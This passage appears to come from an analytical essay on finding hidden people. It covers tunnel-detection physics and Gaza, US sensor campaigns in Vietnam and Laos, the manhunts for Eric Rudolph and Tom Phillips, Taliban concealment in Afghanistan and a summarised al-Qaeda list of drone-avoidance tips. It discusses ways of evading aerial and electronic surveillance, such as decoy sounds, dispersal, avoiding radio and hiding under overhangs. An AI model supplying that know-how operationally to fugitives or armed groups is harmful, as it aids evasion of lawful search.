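The survey would also take a lot of time and produce many false alarms. Finding a chamber two metres across in the 31 square kilometres of the Ho Bo Woods would take survey lines two metres apart, or 15,500 kilometres of walking. At four kilometres an hour that is nearly 3,900 hours, which a hundred crews could finish in a working week if they could get through the undergrowth. On new but similar ground, the Islamabad software wrongly flagged 1.6% of its images, each covering about 2.5 metres of line. That rate would produce around 100,000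 false alarms across the woods. On irrigated soil the rate was 9.3%, and resetting the alarm level for that plot cut it to 4.2%. A long tunnel is much easier to find than a single chamber, because lines 50 metres apart would still cross it. The links between the Cu Chi tunnels helped people escape, but would have made the network easier for such a survey to find.

Gravity surveys have no fixed depth limit. A tunnel contains air where there would otherwise be soil, so gravity directly above it is slightly weaker. For a long, level passage the reduction is

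reduction = 2 × G × soil density × cross-section ÷ depth

where G is the gravitational constant. A passage with a cross-section of 1.3 square metres, in soil of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, reduces gravity by about 12 parts in a billion from three metres down and by 3.5 parts from ten metres down. Good field instruments repeat their readings to within about five parts in a billion, so the deeper passage disappears in the noise unless the crew averages many readings. Large structures are easier. Pringle and colleagues got a clear signal from a two-storey Cold War bunker in Scotland covering 2,230 square metres. The survey took a week and 166 measuring points, mostly five or ten metres apart. At five-metre spacing, one crew working at that rate would need more than 140 years to cover the Ho Bo Woods.

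Seismic surveys, which send vibrations into the ground and record how they return, have found tunnels and bunkers. They show little detail, partly because the waves are often longer than a passage is wide, and in cities traffic and machinery mask the signal. Passive listening can detect digging, and Olson and a colleague recommended monitoring ground that suits smugglers' tunnels for sound and vibration, according to the University of Illinois College of ACES. Listening would not reveal people sitting quietly in a tunnel that was already finished.

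The United States has tried these methods on its border with Mexico. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in *CBP’s Strategy to Address Illicit Cross-Border Tunnels* (2012) that the border agency had no technology that could "routinely and accurately detect tunnels". Investigators found tunnels through intelligence from criminal cases. The software has improved since then, but the Islamabad test suggests that better software helps most where the tunnel is shallow and a survey of the undisturbed ground already exists.

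### Gaza from October 2023

Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, a little less than the search area in the flying-time example, and had more than two million inhabitants. Israel controlled the airspace, kept drones overhead and intercepted telephone traffic. On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which the attackers killed around 1,200 people and took 251 hostages (Shurafa, Magdy and Lidman, 2026, *Palestinians hold mass funeral for 112 bodies finally recovered*). Gaza's Health Ministry says the Israeli offensive that followed killed more than 73,000 Palestinians.

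Negotiation brought home far more living hostages than force did. Three ceasefire agreements freed 105 living captives in November 2023, 30 in early 2025 and 20 in October 2025. The 2025 releases included two Israelis whom Hamas had held since 2014 and 2015. Israeli troops rescued eight hostages alive in two years of war. At least six were in apartments, and soldiers found another, Qaid Farhan al-Qadi, alone in a tunnel in August 2024. *7 Octobre : trois ans après, tous les otages ont-ils été retrouvés ?* (Martel, 2026) reports that Israel had recovered all the captives, living and dead, by the third anniversary of the attack. Many hostages spent at least part of their captivity above ground, so tunnels only partly explain why troops rescued so few.

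Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza who planned the attack, evaded Israel for just over a year. The Israeli army later released video of him walking through a tunnel in Khan Younis three days after the attack. American officials said that he had stopped communicating electronically and used couriers instead, and that the United States had given Israel ground-penetrating radar to help map the tunnels. On October 16, 2024, an Israeli infantry patrol in Rafah exchanged fire with three men who were moving between buildings. One of them went into a house alone, and the soldiers flew in a small drone, which filmed him sitting wounded in an armchair. The soldiers noticed that he looked like Sinwar only after he was dead, and dental records confirmed his identity. The patrol had not been looking for him there. Israeli officials said that months of operations had limited where he could move, which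 is plausible, though they also had reason to play down the role of luck.

Software for analysing intelligence had not found him. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that its users knew it was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing sources. Whichever account is right, programs of this kind rely on data such as phone records and movements, and a man underground who sends handwritten notes produces very little of it.

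Many Israeli officials blamed the slow progress instead on fear of killing the hostages. The army said it held back where it believed there were captives. It had reason to be cautious. In December 2023 Israeli soldiers mistakenly shot dead three hostages who had escaped their captors and were carrying a white cloth. In August 2024 captors in a Rafah tunnel killed six hostages as Israeli troops operated in the area. So the army may have known roughly where some hostages were and decided not to go in. If so, their long captivity is poor evidence that people underground are hard to find, and a searcher indifferent to the hostages' lives would have gone in.

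This explanation fits Sinwar less well. Officials had suspected that he kept hostages around him as protection, but the army reported no sign of any in the building where he died, and it does not seem to have known where he was that day. Limited access also mattered, because Israeli ground forces did not enter Rafah until May 2024, after months of international pressure not to. For seven months, soldiers could not search that part of Gaza on foot.

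The search for Hadar Goldin's body separates some of these explanations, because he was already dead and searchers did not have to fear for his life. Hamas fighters killed Goldin, an Israeli officer, in Rafah in 2014 and took his body into a tunnel. For most of the next eleven years, however, the searchers could not enter Rafah. According to Ynet's *The double agent, Hamas commander's blunder and tunnel hunt* (2026), a small intelligence team worked on the case for nearly nine years under an officer identified as Colonel M. The remains returned to Israel in November 2025, and Ynet gives much of the credit to a double agent and a mistake by a Hamas commander.

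The tunnel that had held Hadar Goldin's remains ran for more than ten kilometres beneath a crowded neighbourhood, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A year later, IDF reveals how it brought Hadar Goldin home*. The same newspaper's *IDF seals tunnel where Hadar Goldin’s remains were held* put the complex at 16 kilometres and reported that the army needed three months and more than 30,000 cubic metres of concrete to seal it. Senior Hamas commanders had also used the tunnel, so people were regularly passing through the place the team spent years trying to find.

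## Hiding under forest: Vietnam, Eric Rudolph and Tom Phillips

A forest hides people less completely than a tunnel, but it needs no digging and can cover thousands of square kilometres. The Viet Cong kept large bases under the trees in remote parts of South Vietnam, as well as in tunnels at Cu Chi. Eric Rudolph, an American wanted for bombings, later hid in forest for five years, and Tom Phillips, a New Zealand father, did so for almost four.

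### What a canopy blocks

An aircraft sees the ground under trees only along lines that miss every leaf. Ecologists measure foliage by the leaf area index, the total area of leaf above each square metre of ground. If the leaves hang at random, a line straight down gets through with a probability of about

gap = e^(−L ÷ 2)

where L is the index. The reasoning is the same as for Koopman's formula, with thin layers of leaves in place of pieces of a flight. The 2 is there because a leaf tilted at random blocks, on average, half its own area.

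A dense tropical forest might have an index of 5, which gives a line of sight straight down about an 8% chance of getting through. A line slanting at 60 degrees from the vertical crosses twice as much foliage, and its chance drops to 0.7%. Leaves in real forests clump around the branches, so the true chances are somewhat higher, but the angle still matters a great deal. A searcher has to look almost straight down, which narrows the strip each flight can sweep.

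Season also matters in forests that lose their leaves. If the bare trunks and branches of an Appalachian wood in January block as much of the view as foliage with a leaf area index of 1, about 61% of vertical lines of sight reach the ground. Anyone hiding there in winter needs evergreens, a hollow or a cave. New Zealand's native forest is mostly evergreen, as is much of Vietnam's.

Leaves block body heat as well as light, but a fire can still show through the gaps. Across all wavelengths, embers at 600 degrees give off about 360 times as much heat above the background as the same area of bare skin does on a mild night. A fire 30 centimetres across, under a canopy with 8% gaps, therefore sends up about as much excess heat as two square metres of skin in the open. In daylight, smoke can also reveal the fire's position.

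Crops are hard to hide under forest because they need sunlight. If a hectare of upland rice yields a tonne of grain, it feeds about five people for a year, so a battalion of 400 would need some 80 hectares of fields with few trees over them. Travel also takes people out from under the canopy, onto roads, rivers and clearings. The radio wavelengths that guerrillas used pass easily through leaves, so an aircraft can take bearings on a transmitter from two or more points and plot where the lines cross. At a distance of ten kilometres, an error of two degrees would put a line about 350 metres off, which is too imprecise for bombing but close enough to direct a search.

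### The targeting method of 1964

American intelligence officers in Vietnam developed a method from these clues. In mid-1964 General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, ordered a campaign to harass the Viet Cong's forest bases. Tidwell explained why the bases were worth attacking in *A New Kind of Air Targeting*, an article that the CIA kept confidential until 1993. The Viet Cong needed undisturbed places to train recruits and store supplies. They also spent much of their time growing or collecting food, and a unit that moved risked losing the crop it would need later.

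The method began with ordinary black-and-white photographs, which served as the base map. They had to be recent and of high quality, and they had to cover every area where the Viet Cong might be. Intelligence staff then marked on them any sign that someone was at a particular point, mainly radio fixes, warm spots on infrared images, sightings of Viet Cong, and places where ground fire had hit an aircraft. Staff could also add agents' reports, prisoners' statements and moving objects picked up by radar.

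A photo interpreter studied the picture again at each marked point. A faint line between the trees that had seemed unimportant might be a path if someone had been transmitting beside it. The photographs also helped rule out false alarms, since many warm spots had a peaceful explanation visible in the picture. Without a report to start from, the interpreter could compare a new photograph with an older one of the same ground and look for changes in the vegetation or terrain.

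A unit could also leave before anyone attacked it, so aircraft flew the infrared missions in the early evening. Overnight, interpreters compared the results with the photographs, chose targets and prepared marked-up pictures so that bombers could strike at daylight. On 13 November 1964, ten South Vietnamese air force fighter-bombers made the first such attack, on a small forest base a few miles west of Saigon.

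Tidwell believed that interpreters could have found such bases without a tip-off, despite camouflage, by thoroughly scanning every photograph as it arrived. In practice there were far more photographs than the available interpreters could handle, and they did better when they knew from other information which part of a picture to study. His theory is hard to assess because nobody carried out the complete scan. Software can now scan far more pictures than those interpreters could, but it still can't find a hut that no photograph recorded.

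Tidwell had high hopes for the method. He opened by suggesting that 13 November 1964 might have marked "the beginning of the decline of 'wars of national liberation'", although by the end he thought it premature to say so. The United States committed large numbers of its own aircraft from February 1965 and B-52 bombers from June. Prisoners began to talk of their fear of air attack, and then of food shortages. But the targets were remote, and nobody could check the results of most strikes on the ground. Much of the evidence for success was stories of casualties that emerged weeks or months later. Tidwell also conceded that the enemy's regular forces were still growing, partly because North Vietnamese units were arriving, and he expected this growth to overload the bases.

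That did not happen soon enough to matter. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese were strong enough to attack cities across South Vietnam in 1968, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. In a review of wartime intelligence by Johnson and colleagues, nearly three in four of the officers asked who had served at the lower levels of ground operations said that intelligence collection had been inadequate for their needs. In jungle, American units "seldom had accurate advance knowledge" of where enemy units and base camps were. The information often took too long to pass through headquarters. The Viet Cong had also learned to put their transmitters away from the units that used them, which made radio fixes unreliable, and to prepare spare bases.

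The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tidwell judged the method by the bases it found, and he had no way of counting those it missed. The officers judged it by whether they knew what was in the patch of forest they were about to enter. The officers' verdict also has limits, because Johnson and colleagues interviewed a small sample, and their findings on ground operations mostly concern the early years. They thought intelligence had improved later, as data accumulated and commanders linked sensors directly to forces that could strike.

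Even if the method had worked as well as Tidwell hoped, he did not think it would clear the forest of fighters. He expected it to break up the regular army, which needed heavy weapons, ammunition and settled bases, but thought small groups of guerrillas could probably continue to operate. A group that only wants to stay alive can do without most of the things that made the bases visible, although it still needs food.

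### Sensing people and trucks under the trees

American forces also tried to detect people without seeing them. They used "people sniffers", which most units found unreliable. The device dampened the air it drew in and then let it expand, so that a droplet formed around each tiny particle and scattered a beam of light. A backpack version tended to detect the soldier carrying it, so the army moved the device to helicopters that flew just above the treetops.

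Detecting smoke was appealing because smoke from a cooking fire passes through a canopy that blocks a camera. But smoke also drifts, so a reading showed only that there was a source somewhere upwind, and a villager's fire or a smouldering bomb crater could produce the same reading as a guerrilla's fire. Some versions of the detector responded to ammonia, which sweat and urine give off. Viet Cong fighters reportedly hung containers of urine in the trees so that the Americans would attack empty forest. The Ninth Division may have had better results partly because it operated in the Mekong Delta, where much of the land was open rice fields and helicopter crews could more often see what had set off the alarm.

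The largest attempt was in southern Laos, on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths by which North Vietnam sent troops and supplies to the South. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had planned a manned barrier along the border between the two Vietnams and electronic sensors to watch the trail. Only the electronic part went into service. The United States used it in seven bombing campaigns, all called Commando Hunt, between the autumn of 1968 and the spring of 1972. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), a history for the US Air Force, covers these campaigns.

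Aircraft dropped two main kinds of sensor along the roads. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and registered vibration, and acoustic sensors hung in the brush and picked up sound. Aircraft overhead relayed their signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts used computers to follow the traffic without anyone needing to see the trucks. If two sensors 200 metres apart registered the same convoy 40 seconds apart, it was moving at 18 kilometres an hour, and the analysts could work out when it would reach a point that aircraft could bomb. Gunship crews also hunted the trucks, flying transport aircraft fitted with side-firing guns and night sensors.

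For the dry season of 1970 to 1971, the Air Force counted more than 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged, more than some American estimates of North Vietnam's entire fleet. Crews made these counts from the air at night, and they could easily count a truck that had stopped or caught fire as a loss even if the drivers later repaired it. Reconnaissance aircraft found far fewer wrecks by day, and sceptics joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" that came out at night to consume them. In 1971 a staff report to the US Senate found that officials generally took about 30% off the figures as a rule of thumb. The true number of losses is still unknown.

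North Vietnamese troops could also fool the sensors. According to several accounts, they played recordings of truck engines and drove animals past the microphones, and American aircraft bombed the empty road. A sensor that registers only sound or vibration is easier to fool than a camera, because the decoy has to match the truck in just one respect. It is unclear how often this worked, because most of the people involved had reasons to exaggerate. The stories made the North Vietnamese look clever and helped American critics make the system look ineffective.

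Nalty concluded that the campaigns only inconvenienced the enemy. He blamed the cover of the jungle, the limits of the technology, poor information about the trail, and the resilience of the North Vietnamese, who decided when to fight. In March 1972 they invaded South Vietnam with forces that the campaigns were supposed to have starved of supplies. The invasion did not overrun the country, so the bombing may have weakened it, but the invasion also ended Commando Hunt.

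Officers involved in the bombing were nonetheless much more satisfied with their intelligence than officers on the ground. Johnson and colleagues found that the systems for locating moving vehicles sometimes produced more targets than the aircraft could strike, although many truck parks went undetected and analysts often could not tell whether a known one was in use. Finding trucks was therefore only part of the difficulty, as North Vietnam could also send more trucks and repair roads after attacks.

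The trail is also weaker evidence about people than about vehicles. Trucks are heavy, loud and confined to roads, and the campaigns attacked troops on the move only for a brief time. So the sensors performed best against targets much easier to detect than a man on foot. But we can infer little from the technology of 1970 about what is possible now. The foreword to Nalty's book warns that "what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another".

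### Eric Rudolph

Rudolph had no crops, supply trucks or radio network. Between 1996 and 1998 he bombed the Atlanta Olympics, two abortion clinics and a gay nightclub, killing two people and injuring more than a hundred. Witnesses noted his licence plate after the last bombing, in Birmingham, Alabama, in January 1998. He fled to the mountains of western North Carolina, where he had spent part of his youth, and hunters soon found his abandoned truck in the woods.

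At its height, the hunt for Rudolph involved about 200 federal agents with dogs, helicopters and heat-sensing cameras, and the FBI offered a reward of one million dollars. Much of the search took place in and around the Nantahala National Forest, which covers a little over 2,000 square kilometres, so there was about one agent for every ten square kilometres. The force that searched the Ho Bo Woods in 1966 was some 2,500 times denser, and it mostly failed to find the tunnels. The agents also had caves and old mines to check.

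In July 1998 Rudolph visited George Nordmann, an acquaintance who owned a health food shop, and asked for supplies. Nordmann hesitated. Rudolph later took a large amount of food and a truck from Nordmann's house and left $500. Nordmann waited before telling the police. His was the last confirmed sighting of Rudolph for nearly five years, and the search shrank to a few agents.

Rudolph later said that he lived on game, acorns, vegetables from gardens, food thrown away by shops and restaurants, and grain that he stole from farmers' silos and buried in containers. He had to carry the grain to his stores, but he could then stay hidden for long periods, so people had fewer chances to see him.

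Many investigators suspected that local people were helping Rudolph. Some residents sympathised with his views or disliked the federal agents, and shops sold T-shirts reading "Run Rudolph Run". When the police caught him, he was fairly clean, with a trimmed moustache and shoes in good condition. The shoes are weak evidence of help, since he raided bins and houses and could have found them there. He denied having help, and prosecutors never charged anyone with giving it.

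In the early morning of 31 May 2003 Jeffrey Postell, a 21-year-old police officer on an ordinary patrol in the small town of Murphy, saw a man behind a grocery shop and thought he was interrupting a burglary. The man was Rudolph, who had been looking for food in the rubbish. He gave a false name, but officers at the police station worked out who he was. The searchers had also missed more than 100 kilograms of dynamite that Rudolph had hidden in the same mountains. He told the government where it was in 2005, as part of a plea agreement.

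If Rudolph told the truth about his helpers, he comes closer than almost any other well-documented fugitive to having survived without a support network. He still depended on grain that other people grew and food they threw away. The search also weakened over time, while a fugitive who survives his first winter has usually learned how to survive the next. His case shows that one man can outlast a large search of a few months, but it is poor evidence about a search that stays at full strength for five years.

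### Tom Phillips

Phillips, an experienced hunter and camper, disappeared twice from around Marokopa, a settlement of fewer than 100 people on the west coast of New Zealand's North Island. In September 2021 he left his pickup truck below the tide line on a beach and vanished with his three children. Police searched by land, sea and air, including with heat-detecting drones, and at first thought the family had probably drowned. After 18 days all four walked back into the family farmhouse. His sister said they had been living in a tent about 15 kilometres inland. The sensors missed them mainly because the searchers were concentrating on the wrong place.

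He took the children again in December 2021, when they were about five, seven and eight. This time the police did not launch a search. ABC News' *Inquiry into New Zealand man who hid his kids in forest* (2026), citing a public inquiry's report, says they kept a "low-key" approach because they wrongly believed that the children's welfare was not at risk. The major crime team did not take on the case until May 2023, after a review found that the case needed more resources, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025).

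The eventual search for Phillips used specialist squads, military helicopters, thermal and mapping imagery, hidden motion-triggered cameras, and drones that flew for 111 hours over two weeks in April 2025, according to New Zealand Police's *Police release further detail about search for Phillips family* (2025). RNZ reported that the military also sent members of its special forces three times, and they included expert trackers, according to Newstalk ZB's *Police end case into Tom Phillips' alleged helpers* (2026). The police were trying to find a campsite or a supply route. They found no campsite while Phillips was alive, which they attributed to the steep ground, the dense bush and the family's regular moves.

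Koopman's formula gives a rough estimate of the drones' chance of finding the family, although the police did not say how much ground the drones covered. If they swept 50 square kilometres an hour over an area of 400 square kilometres, like the aircraft in the earlier example, they would have reached a coverage of about 14 in 111 hours. If each pass had a 5% chance of revealing the family, the flights would have had a 50% chance of finding them. At 1% per pass, which is plausible under evergreen forest on steep slopes, the chance would have been 13%. The drones also flew for only about one hour in every 300 that the family was missing. Their failure is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show that a drone could never have found the camp.

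Like Rudolph, Phillips was not self-sufficient. In February 2022 he went home alone at night for supplies, according to BBC's *How a shootout ended a four-year search for a NZ bushman* (2025). In August 2023 someone saw him at a hardware shop, and the police believed he had bought headlamps, batteries, buckets and seedlings. They also suspected him of a bank robbery in the town of Te Kūiti and several break-ins. In August 2025 security cameras filmed a man the police took to be Phillips, with one of the children, taking groceries from a shop in the village of Piopio. Such trips exposed him to cameras, alarms and witnesses.

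Most of the useful information came from people who met the family by chance. On 28 May 2023 a man knocked at a house on the main road to Marokopa and asked for help starting his car. The woman who lived there and her mother-in-law drove him to it and saw children inside. News Wire's *Tom Phillips inquiry finds agencies could have brought the children home sooner* (2026) reports that the woman rang the police about 90 minutes after he knocked and said her mother-in-law thought he was Phillips. A patrol set out 27 minutes later, but a dispatcher sent it to another call, and the police closed the job without visiting the house or the car. Nobody made the connection until September, when the woman, who had photographed the man at her door, recognised his boots in news coverage of the bank robbery and reported the sighting again.

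The inquiry considered this the first credible sighting of the children in nearly 18 months. Jill Rogers, a deputy commissioner of police, called it a "golden opportunity" but denied that following it up would have changed the outcome. She has a point about that afternoon, since the family had a working car and a lead of nearly two hours. Her argument is weaker for the following weeks, because a search starting from the sighting might have found one of the family's camps. After the children were recovered, searchers found the car pushed down a bank near two of them.

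The police got another lead by chance in October 2024, when teenage pig hunters met Phillips and the children on farmland near Marokopa and filmed them. The police searched for three days with police and army helicopters and found nothing of significance. This search is better evidence than the drone flights that the bush hid the family, because the police knew where and when they had just been seen.

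But the police also decided against an aggressive search, because Phillips had guns and they thought he would put the children in danger rather than surrender. New Zealand Police said that officers had occasionally detected the family in transit, but never when they could step in safely. As with the hostages in Gaza, the searchers were unwilling to act for some of the time the family was in hiding. The inquiry thought the police had been too cautious in other ways, and found that they should have sought surveillance warrants and military help earlier.

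Police have long believed that a small group of people helped Phillips at various stages. In June 2024 they offered NZ$80,000 for information, and immunity to helpers who came forward, but the deadline passed without a breakthrough. They ended their investigation of possible helpers in May 2026 without charges because they lacked admissible evidence, according to New Zealand Police's *Conclusion of Operation Cranmere* (2026). Phillips's parents said they had not supported him in any way. Some residents resented the police, and one told a reporter that officers had treated everyone as guilty. This resentment probably discouraged people from talking to officers.

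Leon Wood, who spent nearly 1,000 hours looking for Phillips on his own, told RNZ's *'That's him and his kids'* (2025) that he had seen him three times, once in a vehicle with another man and twice at holiday cabins. The area had no phone signal, and Wood needed about 45 minutes to reach one. If Wood was right, Phillips spent some of those years in buildings, and the forest explains less of how he stayed hidden. But the sightings are unconfirmed, and one was through binoculars at about 400 metres.

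The hunt ended on 8 September 2025. At about 2:30 a.m., police responded to a burglary at a farm supply shop in Piopio and laid road spikes ahead of a quad bike heading towards Marokopa. Phillips was riding it with one of his children. He shot and badly wounded the first officer to arrive, and a second officer killed him. Information from the child led police to the other two children at about 4:30 that afternoon, at a camp roughly two kilometres from where Phillips died, according to New Zealand Police's *Update 3* (2025). The camp had some built structures, and the family had evidently used it for some time.

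## Learning to hide from aircraft: the Afghan mountains and al-Qaeda's advice on drones

Much of Afghanistan has too few trees to hide an army. When American bombing began there on 7 October 2001, the Taliban, which governed most of the country, hardly tried to hide its forces. Within two months, the fighters who remained could surprise American troops at close range. Biddle reconstructed this change from official records, an inspection of the Anaconda battlefield and interviews with 46 people who had served on the American side, from special forces sergeants to a major general. He interviewed no Taliban or al-Qaeda fighters, so he had to infer their reasons from what they did.

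### From ridge tops to culverts

The Americans sent small special forces teams to join the Taliban's Afghan opponents. The teams picked out targets from the ground and directed aircraft onto them. This was often easy at first, because Taliban fighters stood on ridge crests with the sky behind them, left armoured vehicles in the open, and came out to inspect bomb craters while the Americans were still watching.

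Some of them began to adapt almost at once. American teams reported vehicles smeared with mud as early as 22 October. Biddle's accounts of the fighting over the next six weeks show that the change was uneven.

| Date in 2001 | Place | What American teams could find |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October | Bishqab | Targets 8 to 10 km away |
| 22 October | Cobaki | Observation posts 1.5 to 2 km away |
| 4 November | Ac'capruk | Vehicles and heavy weapons 4 to 5 km away |
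| 5 November | Bai Beche | A trench system, but not all the positions in it |
| 18 November | Tarin Kowt | A column of vehicles on an open road |
| 2 to 6 December | Highway 4, near Kandahar | Some positions only when the defenders opened fire |

Along Highway 4, al-Qaeda fighters waited in culverts and burned-out vehicles. No one on the American side noticed them until their fire drove back the advance. In a counterattack nearby, others used dry riverbeds to get within 100 to 200 metres of the Americans and their allies without being seen.

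Better training explains part of the trend. Many Afghan Taliban quit after their first defeats, and al-Qaeda's foreign volunteers, who were full-time soldiers, took over more of the fighting. But Biddle found that units also adapted at different speeds depending on what had happened to them. The defenders of Bai Beche had seen what bombing did at three other villages, and by 5 November they were under cover. The defenders of Ac'capruk had seen little bombing, and on 4 November their vehicles still stood in plain view. Word travelled slowly to the south, where American aircraft wrecked a Taliban column that drove up an open road to Tarin Kowt two weeks later.

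The comparison is imperfect because al-Qaeda held Bai Beche and might have dug in anyway. Still, units seem to have learned mainly by being bombed. Fighters die learning this way, and it works only if the searcher attacks one place at a time and leaves survivors.

Even a good tip did not always help the Americans find fighters who had cover. Intelligence reports placed a set of bunkers on a hillside at Tash Kanda, in northern Afghanistan, but repeated searches with several American reconnaissance systems failed to find them. American soldiers found them by driving past after the battle at Bai Beche.

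### The search of the Shah-i-Kot valley

In January 2002 reports reached American headquarters that Taliban and al-Qaeda survivors were gathering in and around the Shah-i-Kot valley. *The Coils of the Anaconda* (Grau, 2009) describes the valley as a fortified zone designed by a professional military commander. The American plan, which became Operation Anaconda, was for allied Afghan troops to push in from the west while American infantry blocked the mountain passes to the east.

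Biddle wrote that the Americans searched the valley with every available surveillance system before they attacked. According to the United States Air Force's *Operation Anaconda: An Air Power Perspective* (2005), however, there was no full surveillance effort before the battle because the planners never asked for one. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air forces, learned of the operation on 23 February, five days before its planned start. His headquarters recorded its first good surveillance on the night of 24 February. The heat sensor on Global Hawk, a high-flying drone, had earlier located men, animals and campfires near Tora Bora, another mountain refuge, but the Air Force had since grounded the drone after an accident.

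Biddle's wording could still be literally true, since a grounded drone does not count as available. But bad weather delayed the attack to 2 March, so the concentrated search lasted about six nights at most, some with poor visibility.

Andres and Hukill (2007) report that aircraft and satellites did identify 22 fighting positions and 40 cave entrances in those few days. The ground planners declined a recommendation to bomb them, and their commander, Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, later said that he had not known about them. Andres and Hukill both had ties to the Air Force and blame Army planners in their article, so they had reason to stress what the sensors could do, while Biddle, who was at the Army War College, had reason to stress what the sensors missed.

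Kugler (2007), in *Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan*, a study for the National Defense University, is less critical of the effort. He notes that special forces teams got as close to the valley as they dared in the two weeks before the battle and did not get a clear picture either. From outside, the valley seemed nearly empty. Planners settled on an estimate of 200 to 300 fighters, living mostly in the villages. Kugler thinks there were perhaps 700 to 1,000, most of them on the mountainsides.

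Within hours of the start of the attack, an American gunship fired on the allied Afghan column by mistake, and the column turned back. The infantry flew in anyway. Grau writes that the soldiers saw from their helicopters no women, children, dogs or washing in the villages. Mortars and machine guns then opened fire on the landing zones. One group, which had landed almost on top of a hidden position at a hill the Americans called Ginger, was pinned down for much of the day and left that night.

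Aircraft dropped 751 bombs on the area in the first three days, according to the Air Force report. On Ginger, American infantry later found a command post surrounded by at least five craters from large guided bombs, and the men inside were still fighting. People under enough rock could therefore sometimes survive being found.

The deadliest failure of detection was on Takur Ghar, a mountain of more than 10,000 feet at the southern end of the valley. *Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) describes how a team of Navy commandos preparing to set up an observation post there studied photographs and surveillance reports, and relied on a gunship's heat and television cameras to check for enemies. None of this revealed the al-Qaeda fighters on top, although there were footpaths in the snow and a snow-covered machine-gun pit. The fighters hit the team's helicopter as it landed on 4 March, and seven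 Americans died in the battle that followed.

Snow should have made the search easier, because it records every step. If the paths were already there when the photographs were taken, the failure on Takur Ghar was one of recognition. The traces were visible and nobody connected them with people. Milani warns that what people see in live drone video may depend on what they expect to see, and the same probably applies to photographs. This is the kind of miss that better software might prevent. (Biddle was Milani's adviser, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

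### How the positions stayed hidden

Biddle includes a photograph, taken from almost point-blank range, of an al-Qaeda position under a rock overhang. Without the arrow he added, a viewer could not tell that men had been there.

The fighters also spread out, so each detection revealed fewer of them. A picture might show four men in a crevice instead of forty in a camp. They dug dummy positions to draw fire and attention from the real ones. They kept off the radio. Forces that do this can still send messages by runner or wire, which leaves signals intelligence little to intercept.

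Looking like herdsmen also helped them, because real herdsmen used the same mountains. Biddle saw many herdsmen when he flew over the area in April 2002. The planners had also expected 800 to 1,000 civilians in the villages, so the sight of a person in the valley was not suspicious in itself.

The Afghan mountains are unusually rough, but Biddle argued that useful cover exists almost everywhere. On the site of a 1944 battle in Normandy, he found that woods and buildings covered only 26% of the land, but more than 80% of the one-kilometre squares contained some of either. Someone on foot in such country is seldom far from cover, but is not safe there, because the searcher can see the cover on a map too.

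### How much "fewer than half" supports

Sensors revealed fewer than half of the positions, but they may still have found more than half of the people. If a searcher finds four of ten positions, and those four hold ten men each while the other six hold three each, the searcher has found 40% of the positions but 69% of the men. This is plausible because large positions are usually easier to find. But the sensors may instead have found a smaller share of the people than of the positions, because some of the positions they found may have been dummies or empty.

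Many of the fighters seem to have been somewhere else. If the 22 positions in Andres and Hukill's article were all that the searchers had found, and were fewer than half of the total, there were at least 45. Having 700 fighters in 45 positions would mean about 16 in each, far too many for a crevice. Either there were many more positions, or a lot of the men were in caves or arrived after the fighting began. Kugler reports that sizable numbers came in from outside during the battle.

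The planners' estimate of 200 to 300 fighters was between 20% and 43% of the number Kugler thinks were there. This is not a detection rate either, because according to Andres and Hukill, the planners relied mostly on what local Afghans told them. Andres and Hukill also report that earlier estimates had run as high as 1,500 to 2,000. According to the Air Force report, part of the difference arose because the high figures covered the surrounding region, while the planners had narrowed theirs to three villages. The planners' estimate therefore left out some fighters who were outside those villages.

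The search was too short to show whether more surveillance would have found the remaining positions. If each night had a 10% chance of revealing any given position, the searchers would have found about 47% of them after six nights, which fits Biddle's figure, and 96% after thirty. But the same figure would result if nearly half of the positions were easy to see and the rest, like hiders under solid rock, were invisible from the air. The photograph suggests that some positions were invisible, but how many is unknown because the Americans attacked instead of watching for another month.

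Biddle claimed less than people sometimes draw from his study. He wrote that sensors had found many targets and were crucial to the American success, and that diligent reconnaissance will always uncover part of an enemy force. He also thought that fighters need skill to hide while holding ground, and that those without it stay exposed. He concluded that sensors and bombs could not by themselves break a skilled force that had learned to use cover. This does not show that hidden people are safe, since the Americans eventually took the valley.

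Andres and Hukill count 517 defenders confirmed dead in the battle and another 250 probably dead, and they cite Hagenbeck as saying that precision weapons dropped from aircraft killed most of them. Kugler says only that the Americans killed up to several hundred and that the rest fled. On either account, most survivors had left the valley rather than stayed hidden in it.

### The advice found in Timbuktu

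By 2013 al-Qaeda had written down some of its experience. That January, fighters from its North African branch fled the Malian city of Timbuktu ahead of a French military intervention, leaving behind a photocopied list of 22 tips for avoiding drones. Callimachi (2013), in *Al-Qaida tipsheet on avoiding drones found in Mali*, reported for the Associated Press that the list was in an envelope on the floor of a tax office that Abou Zeid, the group's senior commander in the region, had taken over.

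A senior commander in al-Qaeda's Yemen branch wrote the list under a false name. It first appeared on an extremist website on 2 June 2011, a month after American forces killed Osama bin Laden. Others republished it at least three times, including after drone strikes killed two prominent al-Qaeda figures and after reports of a planned American drone base in Niger, which borders Mali.

Most of al-Qaeda's advice was general and fairly obvious. Wakeman (2013), in *Need to Dodge a Drone?*, summarises it as staying on the move and out of sight, avoiding electronic communication and not meeting in the open. Some of it was outdated or far-fetched, such as setting up dolls to imitate a gathering. The al-Qaeda author also recommended kidnapping Westerners to force an end to the strikes, so he evidently did not expect hiding to be enough.

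The document is good evidence that groups thousands of kilometres apart shared what they knew. In Afghanistan ten years earlier, Taliban units had learned separately, each after it was bombed. The fighters in Mali had written advice before any armed drone targeted them, as the French were then using drones there only to collect intelligence.

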